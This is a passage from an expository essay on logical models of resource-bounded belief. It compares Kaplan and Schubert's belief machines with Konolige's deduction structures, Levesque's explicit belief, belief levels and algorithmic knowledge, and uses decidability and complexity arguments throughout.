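Some of these extra beliefs are also false. For any program P, ask the machine about the sentence "if q, then P halts", where q again stands for the axioms of Q. If P halts, this sentence is a theorem, so a machine that obeys N believes it. If P runs forever, the sentence is false of the natural numbers, because the axioms are true of them. If the machine had no false beliefs about numbers, its answers would solve the halting problem. So any belief machine that obeys N must have a false belief about numbers in every state, even before anyone has told it anything. Unlike the machine that always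 says yes, it can still avoid contradicting itself. For example, an agent that believes it lives in the world where zero is the only number consistently believes every valid sentence of ordinary first-order logic, but it gets most of arithmetic wrong.

Axiom K is easier to satisfy. Kaplan and Schubert observe that total machines can obey it if they are limited in some other way. Their example is a machine that reasons perfectly in propositional logic but accepts no sentence with a quantifier. It could not accept any axiom of Q, since each is a claim about all numbers.

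A machine can also satisfy K without deriving anything. Suppose it believes only the seven axioms of Q, exactly as we stated them. Each axiom begins with "for all", so none has the form "if φ then ψ", and K requires no further beliefs. This machine is total and consistent, and it believes Q, but it does not believe that 2 + 1 = 3. The machine that stores clauses does more but violates K, since it can believe that Fido is a terrier, and that if Fido is a terrier then he is a dog, without believing that he is a dog.

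### An easy guarantee and its price

Kaplan and Schubert also consider axiom D, which forbids belief in any sentence of the form "φ and not φ". A machine could obey it by checking the form of each query and answering no to explicit contradictions. But if it believed φ and "not φ" separately, it could not believe their conjunction. Kaplan and Schubert wanted a machine that obeys D and believes a conjunction exactly when it believes both parts.

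Their solution is a function called DECIDE, which gives each sentence the value 1 for true, 0 for false or 1/2 for unknown. ASK returns yes only if the value is 1. DECIDE works out the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts:

- "not φ" gets 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ and ψ" gets the smaller of the two values.
- "φ or ψ" gets the larger of the two values.
- "if φ then ψ" gets the larger of 1 minus the value of φ and the value of ψ.

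These are the rules of a three-valued logic that Kleene introduced in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* connects his work with partiality in computation, where a procedure may fail to return a value.

A conjunction gets 1 only if both parts do, as Kaplan and Schubert wanted. A sentence and its negation cannot both get 1, so the machine satisfies D. It also satisfies K, because if φ has value 1, then "if φ then ψ" can have value 1 only if ψ does. The machine always halts as long as it can look up the value of each basic statement, because each rule replaces a sentence with shorter ones.

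Kaplan and Schubert conclude that this machine "is a complete propositional reasoner". In the usual sense, such a reasoner believes every tautology, a sentence true in every row of its truth table. The table below applies their rules to three compound sentences.

| P | P and not P | P or not P | if P then P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When P has value 1/2, so do "P or not P" and "if P then P". ASK returns no for both, so the machine does not believe two of the simplest tautologies. If every basic statement has value 1/2, so does every compound sentence, and the machine believes nothing. The remark is correct only for a machine in which no basic statement has value 1/2, since the rules then match ordinary truth tables.

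The machine also cannot believe a disjunction without believing one of its parts, because a disjunction gets value 1 only if one of its parts does. If someone tells it that either Fido is a terrier or Rex is a poodle, but not which, it cannot record this.

Both failures arise because DECIDE never reasons by cases. A person can see that "P or not P" holds whether P is true or false, but DECIDE uses only the current value of P. The four-way conflict does not force this loss on a propositional reasoner, since the agent with the truth table avoids it. DECIDE is faster, though, because it makes a single pass through the query instead of checking every row of the truth table.

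*Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions* describes a more precise alternative to rules like these, called supervaluation. It returns 1 if the query is true however we resolve the unknowns, 0 if it is false however we resolve them, and 1/2 otherwise, so "P or not P" gets 1 even when P is unknown. However, supervaluation requires testing each query for validity, and no procedure can do this for every first-order sentence.

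## How can an agent be made to answer every query?

An agent that believes a little arithmetic and answers every query must miss some consequences of its beliefs. Its designer can still choose which consequences it misses and how much reasoning it does before it answers no.

### Time limits

The simplest method is the time limit described earlier. The agent has a derivation process that would eventually reach a yes for every sentence its rules can derive, and a total procedure that computes a step limit for each query. If the process has not reached a yes within that limit, the agent answers no. The agent therefore answers every query, so its belief set is decidable. The method works with any rules and base beliefs that an agent could store, even the axioms of Q.

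A time limit usually stops the agent's beliefs from being closed under its rules. Suppose the agent believes all its base beliefs, but the limit makes it miss some sentence that its rules can derive. In a derivation of that sentence, each line is either a base belief or follows from earlier lines by one use of a rule. The first line that the agent does not believe cannot be a base belief, so it follows by one use of a rule from earlier lines, all of which the agent believes. The agent's beliefs are therefore not closed under its rules.

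If the derivable sentences form a decidable set, the agent can have a limit and still miss none of them. For example, the propositional agent with the truth table needs only enough time to check every row. If the set is semidecidable but undecidable, the agent will miss some derivable sentences under any computable limit. Otherwise it would answer yes to exactly the derivable sentences and no to all others, which would decide the set. The agent will even miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, it could check a stored list of them first and miss none.

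Suppose, for example, that the program-tracing agent described earlier allows 2ⁿ steps for a query of n symbols, which is about 10⁶⁰ steps for a query of 200 symbols. Two hundred symbols are enough to describe a program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ and stops. The agent's rules can trace this program to the end, but if we ask whether the program halts, the agent will run out of steps and answer no. Raising the limit does not solve the problem, because for any computable limit we can write a program that calculates the limit for the query about itself and then runs for longer. Some limit does give each derivable sentence exactly as many steps as its derivation takes, and every other sentence none, but no procedure can calculate it.

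A time limit also makes an agent's beliefs hard to predict, because they depend on the order in which it tries its rules. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, contrast timeouts with methods that control the effort of reasoning in ways people can understand and explain. Such methods restrict the kind of reasoning an agent does, and this restriction determines how much time it needs.

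### Levesque's explicit belief

One way to restrict the reasoning is to weaken the logic. Levesque's 1984 logic of explicit belief drops the assumption that every statement is either true or false and never both. A situation in this logic may support a basic statement's truth, its falsity, both or neither. It supports the truth of "not p" if it supports the falsity of p, the truth of "p and q" if it supports the truth of both parts, and the truth of "p or q" if it supports the truth of at least one part. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation that supports the truth of the agent's base beliefs also supports the truth of the sentence. Logicians call this relation tautological entailment.

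Suppose an agent's base beliefs are "Fido is a terrier" and "Fido is not a terrier or Fido is a dog". A situation can support both the truth and the falsity of "Fido is a terrier" without supporting "Fido is a dog". That situation supports both base beliefs, so the agent does not explicitly believe that Fido is a dog. The agent also does not explicitly believe "Rex is a terrier or Rex is not a terrier", because some situations support neither part.

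In return, the agent can answer some queries very quickly. If its base beliefs and the query are propositional clauses, it only needs to check whether some stored clause subsumes the query. If one does, any situation that supports that clause also supports the query. If none does, each stored clause contains some part that the query lacks, and a situation that supports exactly those parts supports every stored clause but not the query. For sentences without variables, Kaplan and Schubert's clause-storing machine uses the same test, which requires heavy computation in the same cases.

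Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2004), in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, argue that tautological entailment requires too little of an agent in some cases and too much in others. The inference about Fido is an example of too little. To show that it can also require too much, they give a puzzle in which P and Q are properties, the letters a to g name individuals, and an agent believes these eight clauses:

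- P(a) or P(e) or P(f)
- P(a) or P(e) or Q(f)
- P(a) or Q(e) or P(c)
- P(a) or Q(e) or Q(c)
- Q(a) or P(b) or P(d)
- Q(a) or P(b) or Q(d)
- Q(a) or Q(b) or P(g)
- Q(a) or Q(b) or Q(g)

Something must have both properties, P and Q, although we cannot say what. If a lacks P, there are three cases. If e also lacks P, the first two clauses give f both properties. If e has P but lacks Q, the next two clauses give c both properties. Otherwise, e itself has both. If a has P, then either it also has Q, and so has both properties, or it lacks Q, and the same reasoning with the last four clauses shows that b, d or g has both.

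If we change Q(d) to Q(c) in the sixth clause, the conclusion no longer follows. An agent that reasons by tautological entailment must distinguish the two cases, because tautological entailment agrees with ordinary entailment when no sentence contains a negation. It must therefore solve every puzzle of this kind to answer queries. With quantifiers and an unlimited supply of individuals, this task becomes undecidable, even if every base belief is a simple general clause. An agent can thus fail to conclude that Fido is a dog and still have no total derivation process.

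### Belief levels

Liu and colleagues propose a logic called SL, which lets an agent make the easy inference about Fido but limits the reasoning by cases that the puzzle requires. SL has a series of belief levels, numbered from 0. At level 0, the agent has the clauses it has stored and whatever it can obtain from them by unit propagation. In unit propagation, once the agent has a basic statement or the negation of one, it deletes the opposite from every clause. From "Fido is a terrier" and "Fido is not a terrier or Fido is a dog", it obtains "Fido is a dog". The agent also believes any clause that contains a clause it has obtained, and it can form beliefs in larger sentences from beliefs in their parts. For instance, it believes "p and q" if it believes p and believes q.

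Each higher level allows one more case split. To believe a sentence at level k + 1, the agent may choose a stored clause, assume each of its parts in turn, and check that it would believe the sentence at level k in every case.

Chen and colleagues give an example in a later version of this approach. An agent has stored three sentences:

1. Sally's father is Frank or Fred.
2. If Sally's father is Frank, then Frank is rich.
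3. If Sally's father is Fred, then Fred is rich.

We ask whether the agent believes that Frank or Fred is rich. At level 0 it does not, because no stored sentence identifies Sally's father, so unit propagation has nothing to start from. At level 1 the agent can split on who Sally's father is. If he is Frank, sentence 2 implies that Frank is rich, and if he is Fred, sentence 3 implies that Fred is rich. Any other father would contradict sentence 1, so the agent can ignore that case. The query holds in every remaining case, so the agent believes it at level 1. It does not believe at any level that Frank is rich, because the stored sentences do not imply this.

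Some conclusions need more splits. Liu and colleagues describe a group in which everyone is compatible with Ann or Bob, and Carol is also compatible with Eve or Fred. At least two people are therefore compatible with Carol. The agent needs one split, on Ann or Bob, to find the first and another, on Eve or Fred, to find the second, so it reaches the conclusion at level 2 but not at level 1.

An agent keeps all its beliefs at higher levels, and at every level it draws only valid conclusions. If a propositional query has a suitable form and follows from the stored clauses, the agent believes it at some level. A level equal to the number of stored clauses with more than one part is always high enough. The puzzle has eight such clauses, and an agent needs level 8 of SL to solve it, because at level 7 it does not believe that anything has both properties.

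The level depends on what counts as a split. SL splits only on stored clauses. In the puzzle, this never supplies a negation, so unit propagation has nothing to delete. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) lets an agent split on any basic statement, considering the case where it is true and the case where it is false. The solution above uses at most four such splits in any one case, for example on whether a has P, whether a has Q, whether b has P and whether b has Q. With these splits, the agent solves the puzzle by level 4.

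### What the levels leave out

An agent with belief levels may believe a consequence of its beliefs only at a higher level than the beliefs themselves. For example, if it needs one split to reach p and a different split to reach "if p then q", it believes both at level 1, but it may need both splits to reach q, which puts q at level 2. Liu and colleagues prove that if p is a basic statement and q is a clause, the agent believes q at the sum of the other two levels. For sentences of almost any other form, they show that the agent believes q at some level, but that level can be higher than the sum.

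Inferences that look easy can fail at level 0. In the logic of Klassen and colleagues, an agent can store both "Fido or Rex is a terrier" and "If Fido or Rex is a terrier, then the kennel is noisy" without believing at level 0 that the kennel is noisy. To reach that belief, it needs one split, on whether Fido is a terrier. Rephrasing a sentence can also change its level. In SL, an agent may believe "p and (q or r)" at level 1 but not the equivalent "(p and q) or (p and r)". Liu and colleagues accept this deliberately, because an agent that could always make this change would solve their puzzle by repeating it.

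SL can also answer first-order queries. Liu and colleagues prove that for each fixed level, a procedure can answer every query if the stored sentences are clauses about everything, possibly with named exceptions. An example is "Dan is compatible with everyone except Bob and Carol." The domain is infinite, but the individuals not named in the query or the stored sentences are interchangeable, so the procedure can use a few of them to stand for all the rest. In the full compatibility example, the stored sentences name six people and use at most two variables each. To find out whether Fred is compatible with Ann, the procedure needs to consider only the six named people and two stand-ins.

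This result depends on a restricted language, in which stored sentences cannot contain expressions such as "the mother of x" or claims that something exists without naming it. An agent therefore cannot store Q, which uses an expression for "the next number" and includes the claim that every number other than 0 immediately follows some number.

In this language, no procedure can calculate, for every query, a level high enough to settle it. If one could, the agent could decide what follows from its stored sentences in ordinary first-order logic by answering each query at that level. Liu and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable even when the stored sentences contain no disjunctions. An agent that moves up a level after every no may therefore never stop, although it gets an answer at each level.

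### The cost of a higher level

Liu and colleagues show that the time needed to answer a propositional query grows at most in proportion to (ln)ᵏ⁺¹, where l is the length of the query, n is the length of the stored sentences and k is the level. If the query has length 10 and the stored sentences have length 1,000, the bound is about 10⁴ steps at level 0, 10⁸ at level 1 and 10³⁶ at level 8, ignoring constant factors. Answering queries is therefore manageable at a low fixed level but may not be at a high one.

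Chen and colleagues studied the case where the level is part of the problem instead of being fixed in advance. They found that answering queries is then PSPACE-complete for sentences without quantifiers. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long that takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any of these. Ordinary reasoning without a limit is in co-NP, a class within PSPACE that most experts think is smaller. Limiting an agent's case splits can therefore make its task harder.

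The reason is that the agent has to spend its splits well. Suppose it knows that a picnic is off on a Saturday whether or not Ann is away, and on any other day whether or not Bob is away. It has stored this as four separate clauses:

- If it is Saturday and Ann is away, the picnic is off.
- If it is Saturday and Ann is not away, the picnic is off.
- If it is not Saturday and Bob is away, the picnic is off.
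- If it is not Saturday and Bob is not away, the picnic is off.

An agent that first splits on whether it is Saturday needs only one more split in each case, on Ann or on Bob. If it starts with Ann, it must still split on the day and then, if it is not Saturday, on Bob, so an agent limited to two splits would fail. An agent with no limit can split on everything in any order, but a limited one must find an order that works. This search resembles a game in which one player chooses what to split on and an opponent chooses the answer.

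The table gives the full classification by Chen and colleagues. A "term" is something whose value the agent can split on, such as "Sally's father", and a "name" is a possible value, such as "Frank". Quantities marked "varies" or "parameter" can grow with the problem, but Chen and colleagues treat a parameter's effect on the running time separately.

| Terms | Level | Names | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
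| any | constant | any | polynomial time |
| constant | any | any | polynomial time |
| varies | varies | any | PSPACE-complete |
| varies | parameter | varies | AW[P]-complete |
| varies | parameter | parameter or constant | W[P]-complete |
| parameter | varies or parameter | varies | co-W[P]-complete |
| parameter | varies or parameter | parameter or constant | fixed-parameter tractable |

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if its running time grows as the same power of the input length whatever the parameter, although the parameter may multiply that time by a large factor. Experts do not expect the problems labelled W[P], co-W[P] or AW[P] to be fixed-parameter tractable. The known procedure for belief level k takes time proportional to at most 2ᵏmᵏ⁺³, where m is the combined length of the query and the stored sentences, so each extra level multiplies the bound by 2m. The classification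 suggests that no procedure will avoid this kind of growth in general.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often agents need high levels. Chen and colleagues argue that low levels should be enough for the average problem a person or robot meets in a day, and cite earlier experiments with Sudoku and Minesweeper. These are narrow domains, so the evidence for everyday reasoning is weak. As Klassen and colleagues explain, a belief level describes what an agent would believe if it made a certain effort, and some other part of the agent must choose the level.

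### Depth limits inside the rules

Konolige wanted to limit an agent's effort without giving up closure, so he put the limit into the rules. One way to do this is to tag each sentence with the depth of its derivation. Modus ponens, which leads from p and "if p then q" to q, must then take the tags into account. If p has tag i and "if p then q" has tag j, the agent derives q with tag max(i, j) + 1, unless this exceeds a fixed limit N.

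Take the agent that believes that Fido is a terrier, that terriers are dogs, that dogs are mammals and that mammals are animals, and let N be 2. These base beliefs have tag 0. The agent can derive that Fido is a dog, which gets tag 1, and then that he is a mammal, which gets tag 2. It cannot derive that he is an animal, because that belief would need tag 3. Its beliefs are still closed under the tagged rule, since no permitted use of the rule remains. An agent with finitely many base beliefs can derive only finitely many sentences this way, so it can also answer every query.

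However, closure now holds only for tagged sentences. An observer who ignores the tags will find that the agent believes that Fido is a mammal and that mammals are animals, but not that Fido is an animal. Like the agent limited to two steps, it would come to believe that Fido is an animal if someone told it that Fido is a mammal, because it would store that sentence with tag 0.

Kaplan and Schubert object that the tagged rule is unsound under the ordinary semantics. A sound rule must lead from true premises to a true conclusion however we interpret the vocabulary. If a tag is part of what a sentence claims, some interpretations make both premises true but the conclusion false, because its claim about depth is false even though q is true.

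A defender of the rule could treat tags as mere labels, so that q with tag 2 is true exactly when q is. The rule is then sound, because q follows from p and "if p then q". But two sentences that differ only in their tags then mean the same thing, and the agent can believe one without the other. The defender could instead give the tags a meaning, so that q with tag 2 means that q is true and has a derivation of depth at most 2 from the base beliefs. The rule is sound under every interpretation that gives the tags this meaning, but the agent's sentences about Fido are then partly about its own reasoning.

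### Konolige's chess rules

Konolige fixed the meaning of the vocabulary in his chess example. His rules, which Moore and colleagues reprint, concern sentences that state the value of a board for a player. The value is 1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each sentence also gives the depth of the search behind the value, and says whether the value is exact or an estimate. The agent derives these sentences as follows:

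- If the game is over, the value is exact and the depth is 0.
- If the opponent is to move, the value is the lowest among the boards that the opponent can reach.
- If the player is to move, the value is the highest among the boards that the player can reach.
- The agent may assign any board an estimated value with depth 0.

When the agent combines values, the new depth is one more than the largest depth among the boards it considered. The new value is exact only if all the values it combined are exact.

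For example, suppose Black is to move and has three options. Two lead directly to boards where White has checkmate, so each has value 1 for White and depth 0. The third lets White choose between a draw and a checkmate, so it has value 1 and depth 1. The lowest of the three values is 1, so the original board is a forced win for White with depth 2.

Konolige limited the search by blocking any rule application that would produce a depth greater than N. The agent can still derive the forced win in this example if N is at least 2, but can reach only an estimate if N is 1. Every exact sentence it derives is true of chess, because the depth in an exact value describes the game tree below the board position rather than the agent's reasoning. The objection to tagged modus ponens does not apply to these exact values because Konolige allowed only interpretations in which the vocabulary describes chess.

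The agent can still treat a certain win as only an estimate. Suppose White can give checkmate in one move but also has a legal move that leads to a long game. The rule for the player's own move requires values for all the boards that White can reach, and the result is exact only if all those values are exact. The agent cannot search the long game to its end, so it has to estimate the value of that board. It therefore gives the current position the value 1 only as an estimate, even though the checkmate alone proves that White can win. An extra rule could fix this, but the designer would have to notice the problem first.

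### Why termination does not make a search feasible

Because chess is finite, an agent using Konolige's rules can answer every query about an exact value in finite time, even without the limit N. Without that limit, the agent's belief set includes the answer to whether White can force a win from the start, as the two programs in *Belief and Incompleteness* assumed.

This guarantee has little practical value, as a rough calculation shows. If every position had 30 possible moves and every game lasted 40 moves for each side, there would be 30⁸⁰ possible games, or about 10¹¹⁸. A computer that examined a trillion trillion games per second would need more than 10⁸⁶ years. Skipping moves that provably cannot affect the result could reduce the number of games to about 10⁵⁹ at best, which would still take the same computer more than 10²⁷ years. Real games can also last much longer than 40 moves.

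A designer who wants an answer before the next move must therefore limit the amount of work as well as prove that it will end. With N fixed at four, the agent examines about 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences of moves, which is feasible. For most positions, it relies on its estimates instead of exact values.

### Allowing "don't know"

An agent that answers "no" after a limited search gives the same answer whether it has established that its information leaves the sentence open or has run out of time. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi distinguished these cases in their theory of algorithmic knowledge (1994). Each agent has an algorithm that takes a query and the agent's current data, and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent algorithmically knows a sentence if the algorithm returns "yes".

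The algorithm is sound if its "yes" and "no" answers are correct. "Yes" means that the sentence is true in every situation compatible with the agent's data. "No" means that it is not true in all of them, though it may still be true. "Don't know" means that the algorithm has not determined whether the data imply the sentence. In Kaplan and Schubert's DECIDE function, the value 1/2 instead means that the truth of the sentence is unknown.

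We can build an algorithm that answers every query for an agent with finitely many first-order base beliefs. It alternates between searching for a proof of the query from the base beliefs and searching for a finite interpretation in which the base beliefs are true and the query is false. It returns "yes" if it finds a proof, "no" if it finds such an interpretation, and "don't know" if neither search succeeds within a fixed number of steps. The algorithm is total and sound, and the sentences for which it returns "yes" form a decidable set.

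The agent's knowledge is still not closed under logical consequence, because the proof of a consequence may take too long to find. A longer search will turn some answers of "don't know" into "yes" or "no", but others will never change. The earlier example about "less than" has neither a proof nor a finite interpretation that makes it false, so with no base beliefs, the algorithm would return "don't know" however long we let it search.

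A better algorithm could recognise this case, but no algorithm can eliminate every "don't know". A total algorithm that correctly answered "yes" or "no" whenever we asked whether a program halts would solve the halting problem.

If K is a total algorithm whose definite answers about halting are always correct, we can write a program for which K gives no definite answer. The program runs K to check whether the program itself halts, then halts if K returns "no" and runs forever otherwise. Either "yes" or "no" would be incorrect, so K must return "don't know". We therefore know that the program runs forever, even though K leaves the question undecided.

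For a planner, "don't know" is still more useful than an unexplained "no". When the person who wants to call Smith checks whether they know the number, a "no" means that more thought will not help and they should look it up. A "don't know" means that they might work it out by thinking for longer, though looking it up may be quicker.

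## What does a model gain by letting derivation run forever?

A modeller who guarantees an answer to every query must restrict either what the agent can express or what it can derive. Without that guarantee, the modeller can count a sentence as believed if the agent's rules would derive it in some finite number of steps. The belief set is then semidecidable, and strong enough rules make it undecidable.

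### Describing an agent by its rules

A reasoning program needs both rules and a control strategy, which sets the order in which it tries them. But if everything the rules can derive counts as a belief, that order doesn't affect what the agent believes, so the modeller can leave the control strategy out.

Suppose an eavesdropper has intercepted an encrypted message, an encrypted copy of the key that unlocks it, and a second key that unlocks the first. He can recover the first key and then the message. Pucella models him with rules such as "from an encrypted message and the key that unlocks it, derive the message". An observer who knows these rules can conclude that the eavesdropper has the decrypted message, even without knowing what he tries first.

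Pucella also shows how to turn an agent's rules mechanically into axioms for the observer. The decryption rule becomes "if the agent knows that he has the encrypted message and knows that he has its key, then he knows that he has the message". No such axiom holds if the model lets the agent use arbitrary algorithms, because an algorithm might recognise both items and never combine them. Pucella concentrates on decidable systems, but the axiom requires only that the agent's knowledge be closed under his rules, so it would hold even if those rules were undecidable.

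### Predicting beliefs

Closure also makes beliefs easier to predict. In *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, Wooldridge calls the belief states an agent could actually be in "legal" and uses them to define safe prediction. An observer who knows some of the agent's beliefs can safely predict another if it occurs in every legal state that contains the known ones.

The earlier rules lead from "terrier" through "dog" and "mammal" to "animal". If the agent's beliefs are closed, every legal state that contains "Fido is a terrier" also contains "Fido is a dog", "Fido is a mammal" and "Fido is an animal", so the observer can predict all three. But news about Rex can stop the agent limited to two steps from deriving anything about Fido, so an observer who knows only that this agent believes Fido is a terrier can predict none of them.

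Derivation with these rules always terminates, so an agent using them can have closed beliefs and still answer every query. With stronger rules, the modeller may have to choose between the two. For example, a consistent agent that believes Q and everything that follows from it cannot answer every query.

Wooldridge objects that the predictions may be wrong. Even if an agent's rules are logically incomplete, a model in which it applies them exhaustively will usually include beliefs that the real agent lacks the resources to derive.

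### Competence and arbitrary limits

One reply is that the model describes an agent's competence, meaning what the agent could work out with unlimited time and memory. Someone who has learned long multiplication is competent in this sense to multiply any two whole numbers, although nobody could multiply numbers with a billion digits by hand.

Konolige accepted this use of idealised models. In the paper that Moore and colleagues reprint, he says that logical omniscience is an accurate assumption for the competence of ideal agents, which the original wise men puzzle tests. He also reports that his logic of belief reduces to a modal logic with possible worlds if agents have logically complete rules, so the ideal reasoner is a limiting case of his model. If he had continued to require totality, his model would have excluded this case for full first-order logic.

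Letting derivation run forever also means the modeller doesn't have to choose a time limit. An agent that stops after a thousand steps has a different belief set from one that stops after a million, and the rules give no reason to prefer either number. The union of the belief sets for every possible limit is exactly the set of sentences that the rules can derive.

In *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, Doyle (1989) gives another reason to distrust fixed limits. An agent can often change its own resources by postponing a deadline, reorganising its memory or writing things down. Doyle concludes that no static logic of limited belief is both general and natural. He directs this argument at Konolige too, because a fixed set of incomplete rules is also a fixed limit on reasoning.

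A complete set of rules avoids that objection, but Doyle also rejects the assumption that an agent should draw every conclusion it can. He imagines a tax cheat in a country that executes people who knowingly evade a tax but only fines those who overlook one. He would not pay any extra tax he discovered, so he is better off not reading the tax code. For the same reason, he might avoid working out what he owes from rules he has already read. Doyle thinks an agent unable to avoid unwanted conclusions would be less competent, so a model that includes every derivable conclusion can misdescribe even an agent's competence.

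### Can an agent have an undecidable belief set?

Kaplan and Schubert see no advantage in allowing undecidable belief sets, because agents that have them "obviously can't exist in practice". In their view, such an agent would have to learn infinitely many facts or compute the uncomputable closure of its rules.

It is easy to write a program that stores the axioms of Q and searches for a proof of each query, forever if necessary. The program never has to compute the whole closure of its rules, just as the propositional agent with the truth table never has to write out its infinite belief set. No program can also reject every sentence that does not follow from Q, but the searching program does not need to. The dispute is over whether the sentences it would eventually derive are its beliefs.

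Under Kaplan and Schubert's definition they are not, because ASK must always return an answer. Kaplan and Schubert acknowledge that this requirement is a stipulation based on intuitions about what it means to believe something. Their claim that no agent has an undecidable belief set depends on their definition, so it cannot also be a reason to accept the definition.

Intuitions do not clearly favour total machines either. It seems odd to say that the program already believes the theorem if it would need 10³⁰ years to find a proof, but a total machine can be just as slow, like the earlier one that tests hundred-digit numbers for primality.

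A better argument for totality is that a total machine eventually answers no to any sentence it does not believe, while the searching program never responds to such a sentence. This is a reason to require totality if one thinks that a lack of belief must eventually show in an agent's behaviour, but not if one only wants to know what the agent's rules can derive.

### What each model can describe

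Kaplan and Schubert find that deduction structures and belief machines can each describe agents that the other cannot. Only a deduction structure can have an undecidable belief set. A belief machine, unlike a deduction structure, can reject what it hears, so some machines have no state in which they believe an explicit contradiction. Some belief machines also behave in ways that make simulative inference unreliable. Kaplan and Schubert count this as an advantage, because they can use their model to state which machines an observer can safely simulate.

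To compare the models more closely, they consider only belief machines that meet three constraints:

- **Closure:** Telling the machine something it already believes does not change its belief set.
- **Commutativity:** The order in which the machine learns sentences makes no difference, as long as it accepts them all without giving up any beliefs.
- **Credulity:** The machine believes whatever it is told and never gives up a belief.

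The beliefs of such a machine depend only on which sentences it has been told, so these sentences serve as base beliefs. Kaplan and Schubert also allow only finitely many base beliefs, since no agent could have stored infinitely many facts in a finite time. Both models therefore assign a belief set to each finite set of base beliefs.

One might expect every machine of this kind to have a matching deduction structure. Konolige required each rule to take a fixed, finite number of premises and to be a computable function of them, so applying a rule always ends with either one conclusion or a signal that none follows. Kaplan and Schubert argue that fixing the number of premises only makes sense if the set of rules is finite. Otherwise, one could replace a rule that takes any number of premises with infinitely many rules, one for each number of premises.

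### A machine that finitely many rules cannot match

Theorem 10 in Kaplan and Schubert's paper describes a belief machine that meets all three constraints but that no finite set of such rules can match. Its construction uses two lists of sentences. The first (P₀, P₁, P₂, ...) is an infinite list of tautologies, and the second (w₀, w₁, w₂, ...) contains all the remaining sentences. Each sentence in the second list is paired with the program of the same number, so w₅ goes with program 5.

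TELL adds each new sentence to a stored set. ASK answers a query as follows:

1. If the query is in the stored set, return yes.
2. If the query is the tautology Pⱼ, take each stored sentence wᵢ from the second list and run program i on input 0 for j steps. If any of these programs halts in that time, return yes.
3. Otherwise, return no.

ASK always halts, because it runs finitely many programs for a limited number of steps. The table shows its answers in two cases. In one, the machine has been told only w₅, and program 5 halts after three steps. In the other, it has been told only w₈, and program 8 repeats the same instruction forever.

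| Query | Machine told only w₅ | Machine told only w₈ |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence it was told | yes | yes |
| P₀, P₁ or P₂ | no | no |
| P₃ | yes | no |
| P₄ and every later tautology on the list | yes | no |

The first machine has infinitely many beliefs, and the second has only one. In general, a machine told only wᵢ has a finite belief set exactly when program i never halts.

Suppose finitely many rules produced the same belief sets. We could then determine whether any program i halts by applying each rule once, with wᵢ as the only available premise, and checking whether any rule produces a new belief. This would take finite time, because there are finitely many rules and each application ends. If program i never halts, wᵢ is the only belief, so no rule can produce a new one. If it halts, there are infinitely many other beliefs to derive, so at least one rule must produce a new belief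 at the first step. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no such finite set of rules exists.

In their own proof, Kaplan and Schubert keep applying the rules until they yield nothing new, and conclude that we could then list all the programs that never halt, which is also impossible.

A single rule that runs program i until it halts, counts the steps, and derives the tautology with that number would not be computable in the sense that Konolige required. It would derive P₃ for program 5 but run forever on program 8.

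### How infinitely many rules restore the match

If we allow infinitely many rules, we can match this machine. For each number j, we add a rule that takes wᵢ as its premise, runs program i for j steps, and derives Pⱼ if the program has halted. Each rule has one premise and always finishes. From w₅, rules 0, 1 and 2 derive nothing, and every later rule j derives Pⱼ. From w₈, no rule derives anything. We can no longer use the rules to solve the halting problem, because we would never finish trying them all.

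Theorem 11 in the same paper proves that every belief machine that meets the three constraints has a matching infinite set of rules, one for each combination of a finite set of premises and a possible conclusion. Each rule derives its conclusion if a new machine that has been told the premises answers yes when asked about the conclusion. Every belief of the original machine therefore has a derivation of at most one step.

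We also have to show that applying several rules in a row cannot derive something the machine does not believe. Suppose the machine believes all the premises of a rule, and a new machine told only those premises would believe the conclusion. By credulity, the new machine would still believe the conclusion if we then told it all the original machine's base beliefs. By commutativity, it would also believe the conclusion if we told it the base beliefs first and the premises second. By closure, the premises would then add nothing, because the base beliefs would already have led the machine to believe them. The original machine therefore believes the conclusion too.

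For the agent limited to two steps, which lacks closure, the construction would produce one rule that leads from "Fido is a terrier" to "Fido is a mammal", and another that leads from "Fido is a mammal" to "Fido is an animal". If we tell the agent only that Fido is a terrier, the two rules together would derive "Fido is an animal", which the agent does not believe.

Kaplan and Schubert defend allowing infinitely many rules because this still excludes default rules, as long as new information never cancels a conclusion. They also suggest letting a rule have many conclusions, as long as a procedure can check whether given premises justify a given conclusion. One rule can then match any machine that meets the constraints, because the procedure can query the machine itself. They concede that Konolige did not have such rules in mind, but say that his technical results would still hold. A rule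 like this only restates the machine's answers, so it gives an observer no simpler way to predict them.

### Questions about the whole belief set

The machine in Theorem 10 answers every query, but no procedure can determine, for every i, whether a machine told only wᵢ has finitely many beliefs, or whether it believes anything besides wᵢ. A procedure that could do either would solve the halting problem. If we ask the machine about P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, we will eventually get a yes if it has another belief, but a thousand no answers don't rule out a later yes.

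Even with a total belief subsystem, a planner may be unable to find out whether it knows something. To find out whether it knows Smith's telephone number, the planner must determine whether there is some number that it believes to be Smith's. With seven-digit numbers, it could ask about all ten million possibilities in turn. If there were infinitely many possibilities, it might never finish, even though each query returned an answer. A planner that relies on separate queries therefore needs a finite set of possible answers as well as a total ASK function.

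### When a query has not returned

Suppose an agent searches for an hour without finding a derivation of some sentence. The sentence may not be derivable, or its derivation may take longer to find. The search has ruled out only the derivations it would have reached by then. If the agent's belief set is undecidable, no procedure can calculate, for every sentence, how long the agent must search before it can conclude that no derivation exists, so any computable time limit will make the agent miss some derivable sentences.

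An agent can still use past experience to estimate whether a sentence is derivable before the search returns an answer. Suppose that half of its queries concern derivable sentences, and that it finds nine in ten of those derivations within a minute. Out of 100 queries, 45 will return yes within a minute, and 5 of the remaining 55 will concern derivable sentences. A sentence with no answer after a minute therefore has about a 9% chance of being derivable. The agent needs past queries to get these figures, and they may not apply to a new kind of query.

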